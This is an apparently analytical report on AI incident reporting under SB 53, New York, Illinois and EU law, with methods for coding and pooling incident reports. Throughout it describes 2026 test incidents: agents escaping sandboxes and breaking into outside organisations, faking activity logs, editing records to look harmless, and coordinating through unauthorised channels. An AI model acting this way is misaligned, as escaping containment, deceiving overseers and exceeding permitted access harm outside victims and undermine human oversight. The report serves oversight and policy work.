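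The form must have fields for the date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. An analyst would also want the model's version, the safeguard that failed and how the developer noticed the incident. Cal OES can presumably add questions about these, but the act does not expressly let it require answers. A developer that learns more after filing, such as the incident's cause, "may" amend its report but has no duty to tell anyone.

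The annual summary covers incidents that Cal OES has reviewed since the previous summary, so it can omit reports still awaiting review. A reader judging the summary therefore needs to know how many reports Cal OES received as well as how many the summary describes.

Every three months, normally, large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries may be most of what the office receives, since reportable incidents should be rare. If six companies each filed four times a year, one person could easily read all 24 documents, but the act does not require anyone to read them. It requires Cal OES to restrict access to staff who need to know, and it leaves these documents out of both the annual summary and the provision on sharing.

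The act has other, less obvious gaps. The civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to report applies only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers have the same duty. The act's whistleblower chapter and its reporting rules define "critical safety incident" differently, so a theft of weights that damages only property counts under the whistleblower chapter but not under the reporting rules. The Attorney General must summarise employees' reports each year, but nobody has to combine that summary with the one from Cal OES.

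Cal OES may also accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict, even if that rule does not require any reports to be sent to California. Developers that chose this route would have to tell Cal OES, and large ones would still have to send it their summaries on internal use, but Cal OES might receive none of their incident reports.

### An event that fell below the threshold

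In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state Assembly hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody was known to have been hurt and the damage was far from catastrophic, so the hack did not fit any of the first three kinds of incident.

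The fourth is more debatable. The act's exclusion for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* said the act excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI's test measured hacking ability. In late August, after Snow had spoken, the research group METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That looks like a deceptive way to subvert monitoring. Whether it also showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk" is a matter of judgement, and Cal OES may have been right that it did not.

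The developer makes that judgement first, when it decides whether to file, so the state may never learn of an event the developer considers too small. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the act has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on news stories, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 does not give Cal OES a power equivalent to NHTSA's power to inspect carmakers' records, which NHTSA never used.

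Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) goes further and concludes that SB 53 merely provides "disclosure of intentions". That fairly describes the safety plans that large developers must publish. It fits incident reports less well because they describe past events, but the criticism about verification applies to them too.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the hack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. OpenAI had opposed it, but after the hack the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

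When Mission Local asked about the veto, Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The act requires an annual review, starting by 1 January 2027, but only of its definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The act does not require any agency to reconsider the definition of a critical safety incident, though the Legislature can change it at any time.

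### What California had by late 2026

The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its register of agency reports, showed no summaries filed as of August 2026 and gave 1 January 2027 as the first due date.

Little firm information is available about how many reports have arrived or who reads them. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page that links to the reporting portal, gives no number of reports, staff or budget. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". She also said it had been "no secret" that none of the companies met the act's thresholds when it passed. Her committee lists an *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025* on 27 October, with a background paper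 and a recording. These are the place to start looking for the number of reports or the cost of handling them.

Cal OES shows two small signs of growing capacity. Its California Cybersecurity Integration Center is responsible for the reporting page. In CalMatters' transcript of the August hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), an Anthropic manager says the governor announced a new AI cyber defence group within the centre that day. The group may or may not read incident reports. One of the researchers who worked on a detailed study of how to carry out SB 53 has since joined Cal OES.

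With thresholds this high, a year without a reportable incident is quite possible even if every developer complies, so a first summary with no incidents will not show that the law has failed. But the Legislature would see the same result if developers were not reporting, and the summary will be more informative if Cal OES explains how it checked whether they were.

### New York, Illinois and the federal government

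New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, "largely to align with California's language", according to a report quoted by CalMatters (2025). The Act applies to large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. The Paypers (November 2026), in "New York RAISE Act", reported that the state had opened registration for these developers and that fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

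New York's law differs from California's mainly in its shorter deadline. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting, according to Hochul's announcement, when it determines that one has occurred. A company that takes three weeks to determine this could still report on time. California's 15 days run from discovery, which is also open to interpretation, so an analyst comparing delays in the two states should record both the date of the event and the date the company recognised it.

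Hochul also announced an office within the Department of Financial Services, New York's banking and insurance regulator, to oversee developers and issue annual reports. That makes one office responsible for the work, which matters given what happened after the NRC split up its analysis office. The annual reports could include a study of causes or do little more than list what developers filed. Whoever runs the office will need to check what the amended statute allows it to publish and with whom it may share reports.

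Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think tank's comparison of the three state laws, lists incident reporting among the subjects they share. According to Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026), Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. If the auditors compare a company's internal logs with the reports it filed, they could find incidents that it should have reported, and so provide some of the verification missing in California. A developer should check the Illinois statute for the reporting deadline, the office that receives reports and the confidentiality rules rather than assume that they match California's.

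The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, as Mission Local noted in September 2026, so these state duties have no federal counterpart. Robotaxi companies must still report crashes to NHTSA, and makers of medical devices that contain AI must report malfunctions to FDA, but those duties apply to the product rather than the model inside it. If the same model contributed to a car crash and a faulty diagnosis, the two reports would go to different agencies, and perhaps neither would name the model.

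The White House has reportedly completed a framework for the government to review some models before release. Tech Policy Press' *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes it as voluntary, secret, and limited to closed-source models that meet classified benchmarks for cyber capability. Officials may learn from these reviews what a model can do, but the framework is not a system for learning from incidents after release.

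### The European Union's two duties

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) has one reporting duty for high-risk AI systems and another for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A high-risk system is one used for a listed purpose, such as hiring or credit scoring, or as a safety component of a regulated product. The act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of California's threshold, so the EU's rule covers more models.

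Both duties concern a "serious incident", meaning one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

| Question | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Models with systemic risk (Article 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report? | The provider, usually the company that developed the system | The provider of the model |
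| How fast? | At most 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | "Without undue delay" |
| To which office? | The market surveillance authority of the country where it happened | The European Commission's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| Who must act on it? | The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days | The article does not specify |
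| Who must look for the cause? | The provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action | The provider must document the incident and report possible corrective measures |
| Must anyone pool the reports? | National authorities must notify the Commission, but the article does not require it to study them together | The AI Office receives the reports, but the article does not require it to study them together |
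| What is published? | The article requires no public summary | The article requires no public summary |

The act also requires the authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The EU requires continuing analysis of how high-risk systems perform in use, but each provider has to collect and analyse data only on its own products.

The duty for general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. A voluntary code of practice sets more exact reporting deadlines for the developers that have signed it: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Those developers should also send updates while an incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. SB 53 leaves this follow-up optional.

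The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the dates have moved. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reported in August that the first major amendment to the Act had come into force. During negotiations, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents EU governments, both favoured postponing the requirements to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Companies can plan for those dates but should confirm them in the amended text. Until the requirements apply, the duty to report incidents with high-risk systems has little practical effect.

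### Summaries and causes

A duty to summarise is much weaker than a duty to find causes. Cal OES could satisfy SB 53 by stating that developers had reported three incidents, two of them involving loss of control. The Legislature would learn that such incidents happen, but developers would not learn which safeguard had failed or whether the two loss-of-control incidents had anything in common.

To find the cause of an incident, an office must be able to request logs, obtain a follow-up report and test the developer's explanation. SB 53 does not expressly give Cal OES any of these powers. The EU requires the provider to investigate, and the provider has the best access to the evidence but also the strongest reason to prefer a harmless explanation. None of the duties set out above requires an official to check whether incidents at different developers share a cause.

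SB 53 has broader purposes than the duties it creates. The Legislature found that reporting would let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" to dangerous new capabilities. In a September 2025 analysis, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote that the reporting mechanism was meant to ensure that severe events are "tracked and addressed in a timely manner". The act's duties are a minimum, and it does not stop Cal OES from looking for common causes and including them, in anonymous form, in its summary.

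Other developers also need to learn what the reports show. SB 53 lets officials send reports to several parts of government, but it does not mention other developers, foreign authorities or independent researchers as recipients. When one company reports a flaw, Cal OES has no stated duty to warn others that probably share it. It might still warn them through a general alert, like those NASA sends to the aviation industry, provided the alert reveals no trade secrets.

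### One event in several files

One event can require reports to several offices, and the definitions differ enough that each office may receive reports about a different set of events. These hypothetical cases compare California's rule with the EU's rule for the largest models.

| Event | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No report | Report within five days, if the developer signed the code |
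| A developer loses control of a model and one person dies | Report within 15 days | Report without undue delay, or within ten days under the code |
| A model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, with no harm | Report if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | No report for the deception alone |
| A model's output leads a company to discriminate unlawfully | No report | Report, if it breaches duties that protect fundamental rights |

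Only the second case goes to both. Adding the two files together would count that case twice and each of the others at most once, so the total would not measure anything in particular.

The state summaries will raise the same problem even if the definitions match. If California and New York each report three incidents for a year, there could have been between three and six separate events, and nobody could tell how many from two anonymous summaries. The offices could find out by comparing the full reports. SB 53 allows California to share its reports with "appropriate state agencies" but does not specify whether that includes agencies of other states.

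### When there are very few reports

Anonymous totals conceal companies' identities well when there are hundreds of reports, but SB 53 may produce only two or three a year from a handful of companies. If the summary mentions one theft of model weights, and only one developer has publicly admitted to such a theft, readers will know which company it was. A developer that filed one of two reports also knows that the other came from a competitor.

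Statistical agencies often deal with this by withholding any count below a minimum. Suppose Cal OES reviews an average of three incidents a year, spread evenly over the act's four kinds, and the counts follow a Poisson distribution. The table gives the chance that a count would be large enough to publish.

| Minimum count | Total for one year | One kind of incident, one year | One kind of incident, five years |
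|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 4% | 72% |
| 5 | 18% | 0.1% | 32% |

With a minimum of three, Cal OES could publish the annual total in slightly more than half of all years, but it could almost never publish the number of incidents of a given kind. Combining five years of data would help, but developers would have to wait five years for the information.

For three events, describing a weakness and how to fix it would be more useful than publishing a count. Cal OES could do this without saying how many companies had the weakness or when. It could also ask the developer for permission to publish a fuller account. Companies might often agree if they had already disclosed the incident themselves, as OpenAI did.

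### The case for secrecy

California's constitution requires the Legislature to justify any new limit on public access to official records. For SB 53, the Legislature found that making the reports public might endanger people or hamper the response to an incident. A report might describe an unrepaired security flaw, or a way of getting a model to help make a weapon. Secrecy should also make developers more willing to write frankly. The act requires officials to consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing on a report, and to leave out of the annual summary anything that would compromise them.

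These are good reasons to keep a new report secret, but some expire when the response to an incident ends or the developer repairs the flaw. The exemption from public records requests has no end date and covers the whole report, including parts that would be harmless to publish. KQED pointed out that nobody in Sacramento or Washington can say how often models have escaped control at companies that decided not to mention it. Critics cited by CalMatters also complained that the act's transparency measures do not give the public full visibility.

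SB 53 takes a more moderate approach to safety plans and reports on new models. A developer may remove trade secrets and dangerous details before publishing these documents, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The Legislature could apply the same rule to incident reports once the response to the incident is over. Cal OES may be able to publish reports before then, because an exemption from the California Public Records Act generally allows an agency to withhold a record but does not require it to.

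OpenAI's disclosure shows that a company can publish a good deal about a serious incident, but also that leaving this to the company has limits. OpenAI gave outside investigators access on the condition that they would not examine how well it had responded or how effective its safeguards had been. A government body reviewing incident reports would not have to accept such conditions, although SB 53 gives it no express right to see the evidence.

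The strongest remaining argument for secrecy is that there are so few developers that readers could easily identify the one in a report. That is a reason to restrict what the public sees, but not to withhold the full reports from the offices in New York, Illinois and Brussels that receive reports on the same companies under their own confidentiality rules.

### California's plans to collect more

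In September 2026 Newsom ordered California agencies to develop new AI safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The order convened a group of experts and directed agencies to speed up work under two recently signed laws. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. These assessors and auditors could check whether a developer's reports are complete, although neither law is mainly about incident reports.

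The recommendations of California's Government Operations Agency, which consulted Cal OES, appeared on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they include mandatory baseline standards, independent testing, a power to order the emergency shutdown of a model, and expanded safety incident reporting. The duties in SB 53 stay as they are until lawmakers change them.

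Eight days earlier, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, had published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to carrying out laws like SB 53. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), who wrote it, include several people who worked on the expert report behind the act. They list how to triage incident information among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years, and write that the state will need to ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents. They also defend the act as a first step that will produce evidence for later policies.

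Wider reporting would ease the problem of small numbers and could bring in the near misses that SB 53 mostly leaves out, but it would also give Cal OES more to read. If lawmakers lower the threshold without requiring follow-up reports or paying for technical staff, the office could end up like FDA in the 1990s, with a growing file of reports and nobody assigned to work out what caused the incidents. The same bill could avoid this by specifying who must analyse the reports, what they may demand from developers and whom they must tell.

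## How to analyse AI safety reports across developers

An analyst can practise on several incidents that came to light in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, which prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems during tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, then found that models from both companies had acted against real people and organisations in one of its own tests (*Incident Report*, 2026).

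### Why AI needs different methods

Few companies train the most capable models, serious incidents are rare, and developers replace their models quickly. Suppose a developer expects 0.5 events of one kind a year, as in the earlier pooling example, and releases a new model every four months. The chance that a given model has at least one such event before it is replaced is about 15%, and the chance of two is about 1%. An analyst who groups reports by model will therefore almost never find two events of the same kind in one group. The analyst would do better to group them by something that outlasts a model, such as a safeguard, a tool, a training method or the supplier of a test environment.

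A weakness at a shared supplier can also affect several developers at once. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that after Anthropic widened its search to 481 million transcripts, it counted four cases, all in test environments built by the same outside partner. An analyst would want to know which other developers use that partner.

Models may also behave differently when they think they are being tested, which makes incidents hard to reproduce. AISI could not establish when its agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks on their own) understood that they were dealing with real people. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which AISI published in October, examines why one of these agents, Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to attack a public software project. In Anthropic's own cases, an unreleased research model stopped once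 it concluded that its target was real, but an older model, Opus 4.7, carried on after recognising that its target was real. Investigators who rerun an incident therefore have to recreate whatever made the model mistake real systems for simulated ones, or they may get a different result.

### What to ask for

The team first decides how much to require in the initial report. A short form that every developer completes is more useful than a long one with gaps, provided the team can ask for more later. These fields are a reasonable minimum.

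| Field | What an analyst can do with it |
|---|---|
| Model and exact version | Link reports on the same system and repeat the event |
| Setting (training, test, internal use or public use) | Compare similar situations |
| Task and instructions | Check whether the task invited the behaviour or was impossible |
| Tools and access, including the internet | Find events with the same opportunity |
| Each safeguard, marked on or off | Separate safeguards that failed from those switched off |
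| Outside suppliers | Look for shared causes |
| Dates when the event began, staff noticed it, staff grasped its importance, and it ended | Measure delays |
| How staff discovered it | Learn which kinds of monitoring work |
| Harm, or a near miss and what prevented harm | Score severity |
| Fix, and any test of the fix | Tell other developers what to change |

Sidhu and colleagues offer a template with several features worth copying. The reporter marks each report as initial, follow-up or final, and the receiving office assigns a number that links them. The reporter also marks each date as known, estimated or unknown, so that people using the database don't mistake a guess for a fact. The template has separate fields for what the system did and for the suspected causes.

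Their template has only one field for the detection date, which would have been hard to fill in for the Hugging Face case. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents first gained unintended internet access on 26 May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realise its significance. The alert that led to the full investigation came on 19 July. Depending on which date the analyst uses, OpenAI detected the problem within days or after nearly eight weeks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists triage, investigation and external reporting as separate stages, so the company should be able to date each one.

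Causes can be left until the follow-up report, because early explanations change. In July, Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the model had been told it had no internet access and mistook real systems for part of the exercise. In a follow-up, Anthropic called the actions misaligned, though narrow in scope. It had altered a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. The analyst should keep both the original and revised codes for the cause, with the date of each.

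### Keeping the logs

A form holds only a summary, so investigators will often need the underlying records. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) say the report should include the exact version of the system, a description of its tools, and any parts of the activity log that are not sensitive. They say the developer should keep the rest and hand it over on request, including the complete inputs and outputs of every component, the model's written reasoning, and a record of changes between versions.

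The team then has to decide how long developers should keep these logs. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default period that developers can extend for risky uses or when an investigation begins. They give the example of Anthropic's policy of storing inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it detects a breach of its rules.

Keeping logs for thirty days would have been far too short for the 2026 test incidents. Anthropic's earliest cases dated from April, and it found them on 24 July, at least 85 days later. It could find them because it generally stores the records of its tests. A year would be a sensible minimum for tests and internal use, where customers' privacy is seldom at stake. For public use, a shorter default is easier to defend, but the developer should preserve the relevant logs as soon as anyone reports an incident. Where a business customer's agreement means the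 developer stores nothing, an investigator would depend on the customer's own records.

### Matching reports and counting events

A developer, an outside tester and a victim may all report the same event. An analyst can link their reports by date, model, setting and affected organisation. Wei and Heim expect knowledge of AI incidents to be scattered, as it is for pesticides, where American authorities draw on farm workers, poison centres, doctors and laboratories.

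Deciding what counts as one incident is harder. An analyst could count the misbehaviour in AISI's test as one incident, as ten runs (attempts at a task) in which an agent misbehaved, or as 19 separate actions. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem for AI generally. A practical rule is to count a connected series of actions at one organisation as one incident, and to record the number of runs and actions in separate fields. Totals then stay comparable even if one developer describes its incidents in more detail than another.

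Analysts sometimes need to call the developer to find out whether two reports describe the same incident. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a case from OpenAI's September list in which models exchanged messages through a shared internal system during training. OpenAI's August report on Hugging Face describes very similar activity in May and June. The September list gives no date for the case, so an analyst cannot tell whether OpenAI had disclosed six new incidents or five.

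### Coding and severity

An office with a few dozen reports a year can afford to have two people code every one independently. It should then measure how far they agree beyond what chance would produce. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two readers sort 40 reports into harm and near misses. They agree on 32, or 80%, and each calls 28 of the reports near misses. If they had assigned the labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. Kappa, the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that they achieved, is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. This suggests that they should clarify the definition of a near miss and code the reports again. With only three or four reports, kappa means little, and it is better to discuss each disagreement and write down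 how it was settled.

Categories also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues note that a scheme based on the AI methods of a decade ago would now put most incidents under "other". The team can keep a few stable categories, such as setting and type of harm, and revise the technical ones, recoding old reports each time. A language model, preferably from a developer with no stake in the report, could act as a third reader.

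The team should score the severity of both what happened and what could have happened, using the same scale.

| Score | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 | No effect outside the developer or tester |
| 1 | Unauthorised contact with outside people or systems, no known harm |
| 2 | Limited harm, such as a breach of one organisation's private data |
| 3 | Injury, or serious loss to many people or an essential service |
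| 4 | Death, or loss on the scale that California calls catastrophic |

Readers can keep the score for potential harm from becoming pure speculation by changing only one circumstance and asking what would probably have followed. In AISI's most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer refused it. The case scores 1 for actual harm, but it might have scored 2 or 3 if the maintainer had accepted the code, depending on how many people used the software. Anthropic's most serious case scores 2 for actual harm because Claude gained access to several hundred rows of a real company's data.

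### Finding a measure of exposure

AI has no obvious equivalent of miles driven. A one-line question to a chatbot and a week of unsupervised programming could each count as one use, though the second has far more chances for something to go wrong. Developers can rank differently depending on whether incidents are counted per user, per conversation or per hour of agent work.

The 2026 tests show how much the rate of misbehaviour depends on which runs are counted. Agents misbehaved in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, or one in 12. Anthropic found six such runs among 141,006 in which Claude could have reached the internet, or one in 23,500. The first rate is nearly 2,000 times the second, but AISI was counting attempts at a cyber challenge with the internet deliberately open, while Anthropic was counting a much wider collection of tests. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the difference about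 which organisation was more careful.

The best denominator for agent incident rates is probably hours of agent work, broken down by setting, internet access and whether the safeguards were on. Developers could supply these totals every quarter without revealing what anyone used the models for. Until they do, an analyst can compare the shares of reports that describe each type of incident, as in disproportionality analysis, but with only a few dozen reports the results will be very rough.

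Comparisons within one test are safer, but they can still mislead if one run affects another. By AISI's figures, unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two models were equally prone to such actions and the runs were independent, the chance that at least nine of the ten affected runs would be Mythos 5's would be about 1.7%. However, the runs were not independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. A single bad run may therefore have led to several others.

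### Investigating single cases

A team can investigate every incident if there are a dozen a year. If there are more, it should start with those that score high for potential harm and those that fit no existing category.

Ezell and colleagues sort possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training and standing instructions. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The term does not assume that the agent has a human-like mind. In Anthropic's cases, the open internet connection was a contextual factor and mistaking real systems for simulated ones was a cognitive error. These need different repairs, so an investigator who stopped at the open connection would have closed it without correcting the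 model's judgement.

A model's written reasoning can help to identify the error, but it does not always reflect what caused the behaviour. Replaying the event with one thing changed is a better test. When OpenAI did this by adding the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT's users get, its models became over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI was testing its own product, and the models may have treated the replay as a test, but other developers could repeat the experiment on their own models.

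### Pooling the cases and passing on what they show

Once the cases are coded, the team can put them in one file with a row for each incident and a column for each possible cause. Statistical tests will rarely help with so few incidents, so analysts should read all the cases together every few months and look for a cause that appears at two or more organisations.

| Channel | When to use it | Who receives it |
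|---|---|---|
| Private notice | At once, if others may have the same unrepaired weakness | Everyone who uses the affected model, tool or supplier |
| Alert | When publication would no longer help an attacker | All developers and testers, and usually the public |
| Periodic report | Every six or twelve months | The public, with exposure figures, open signals and decisions |

Private notices should also go to the victims, who may not know that anything has happened. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had detected the intrusion.

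Corrections need to reach everyone who received the original information. In July Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's incident had occurred during CyberGym, a test of hacking ability, and that Anthropic had therefore audited its own runs of that test with particular care. In August OpenAI reported that a related test, ExploitGym, had driven the incident. A central office that linked initial and final reports could have told every developer which test to check.

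### What studies of AI incidents have achieved

Most published analyses of AI incidents rely on news reports. Researchers have used these reports to identify recurring kinds of harm and to compare the risks that developers describe with the harms people report. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports from the AI Incident Database. Two of the researchers sorted the harmed groups into categories and checked each other's labels.

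They accepted that the database had not fulfilled its original purpose of helping engineers avoid one another's mistakes, because news stories contain too little technical detail. Instead, they studied how people and companies responded to incidents. Public acknowledgement was no more likely when the responsible company was easy to identify. Deepfakes, whose makers are often unknown, prompted the strongest demands for new laws. They also found tentative evidence that organisations received more substantial responses than individual users did. These findings are useful to lawmakers but would not help a developer choose a safeguard.

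The database began collecting responses from developers and deployers in 2023, partly to obtain the missing detail, but only 5.8% of incidents added since then include a response. Richards and colleagues also warn that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics. The number of reports per incident ranges from 1 to 58, so report counts largely measure journalists' interest.

Automated collection from the news can also produce entries that are ambiguous or are not incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that gathers news stories and uses AI to summarise them. One entry, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), is about a staff reorganisation, which may matter for safety but would have to be removed from a count of incidents. Another, OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping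 Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), mentions breaches at other companies but adds that no agents left OpenAI's network. Two people classifying the incident from that summary could easily disagree about whether the models got out.

Even a detailed public account of a flaw may not reveal its cause. Ezell and colleagues examined a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that could have exposed confidential data. Public notices described what the flaw allowed but omitted the logs and reasoning that would explain why the model complied, so outsiders could not judge whether the fix was adequate.

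Analysts can learn more from incidents when they have better records. Macrae's study of the first pedestrian death involving an automated car, cited by Richards and colleagues, identified 24 sources of risk because official investigators had published their findings. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of incidents. That figure could not have come from news stories, and it gives developers a practical reason to make it easy for staff and customers to report problems.

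### Coding the 2026 incidents

The table codes the main incidents that the three organisations disclosed or acknowledged by September 2026. "Unclear" means the public accounts used here do not settle the point.

| Incident | Developer of the model | Setting | Live internet access | Delay before discovery | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | OpenAI's cyber tests | Meant to be off, but the models gained it | 54 days from first access to the alert | Stronger isolation and monitoring of models' reasoning |
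| Three intrusions | Anthropic | Cyber tests in a partner's environment | On by mistake | 12–16 weeks for the earliest | Real-time monitoring and stricter checks on suppliers |
| Actions against outsiders | Anthropic and OpenAI | AISI's cyber test | On by design | About 3 days | Tighter network controls and real-time monitoring |
| Posts on a German wiki | OpenAI | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | New disclosure rules |
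| Six further cases | OpenAI | Training in at least two | Used in at least three | Unclear; the earliest dated from October | New disclosure process |

The first three rows all involved tests of hacking ability, with the safeguards that protect public users reduced or switched off. The models could reach the internet in each test, for a different reason each time. None of the organisations had suitable real-time monitoring of the tests. OpenAI later found that if its existing monitors had been running, they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

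The tasks were also often difficult or impossible. OpenAI's test included 198 tasks, out of 898 (22%), that no model had ever solved, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. Some of AISI's agents had faulty instructions that made the task appear impossible to solve within its limits. In two of Anthropic's three cases, Claude went looking elsewhere after it could not reach its intended target. Developers can respond with little effort by checking that each task has a solution and giving the model an acceptable way to stop.

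Reading the files together also changes how an analyst judges a single model. Anthropic wrote that in its own incidents Claude never tried to coordinate with other agents or conceal evidence. At AISI, Mythos 5 offered to collaborate with other agents and, when challenged, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Both accounts can be accurate, but an analyst with only Anthropic's file would have coded the model's behaviour as less worrying than it can be.

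A private warning on Friday 24 July to everyone testing Mythos 5 could have reached AISI just in time. Anthropic identified its three cases that day, one of them involving Mythos 5. The activity at AISI began the next day, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic's account mentions notices on 27 July to its partner and the affected organisations, but none to other bodies testing the model. AISI was able to act on short notice, as it showed on 28 July when it ended all the runs within an hour of its own alert. But a warning might not have been enough, because OpenAI's disclosure had been public since 21 July and AISI acknowledged that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

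These cases cannot show how common such incidents are. They were discovered partly because people looked for them, and Anthropic looked in cyber tests, where OpenAI had found problems. Other developers may have had no incidents or may not have looked. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions that a further review found faults in its test environments that models had used without compromising outside systems. Other companies probably have similar near misses in their records.

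Shared conditions cannot establish a cause. The internet was open and the safeguards were off in all 122 of AISI's runs, but in 112 of them no agent took unsanctioned action. To learn what made the other ten different, an analyst would have to compare them with those 112. Ranking the developers from the table would also be wrong. OpenAI appears most often, but it also disclosed several cases in which nobody outside the company seems to have suffered harm, and it would rank worse for having disclosed them.

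### Measuring the team's performance

An analysis team can be judged on five measures, each of which can mislead.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first reading | Median and longest time from a report's arrival until a person reads it | A good median can hide one urgent report that nobody opened |
| Share coded | Reports coded by two readers within 30 days, divided by all reports received | Readers can code difficult reports as "other" |
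| Signals found before outsiders found them | Confirmed signals that the team recorded before any public account, divided by all confirmed signals | The team may never have received the report |
| Decisions made on signals | Signals on which a named official decided by the deadline, divided by all signals raised | Officials can meet the deadline by refusing everything |
| Lessons adopted elsewhere | Other developers that prove they made a change, divided by those that needed it | A promise can pass for a change |

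Fried and Sabin report that under OpenAI's new disclosure process, the company will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases will take longer. If a developer can publish an incident in six business days, a government office should be able to read an incident report within a day.

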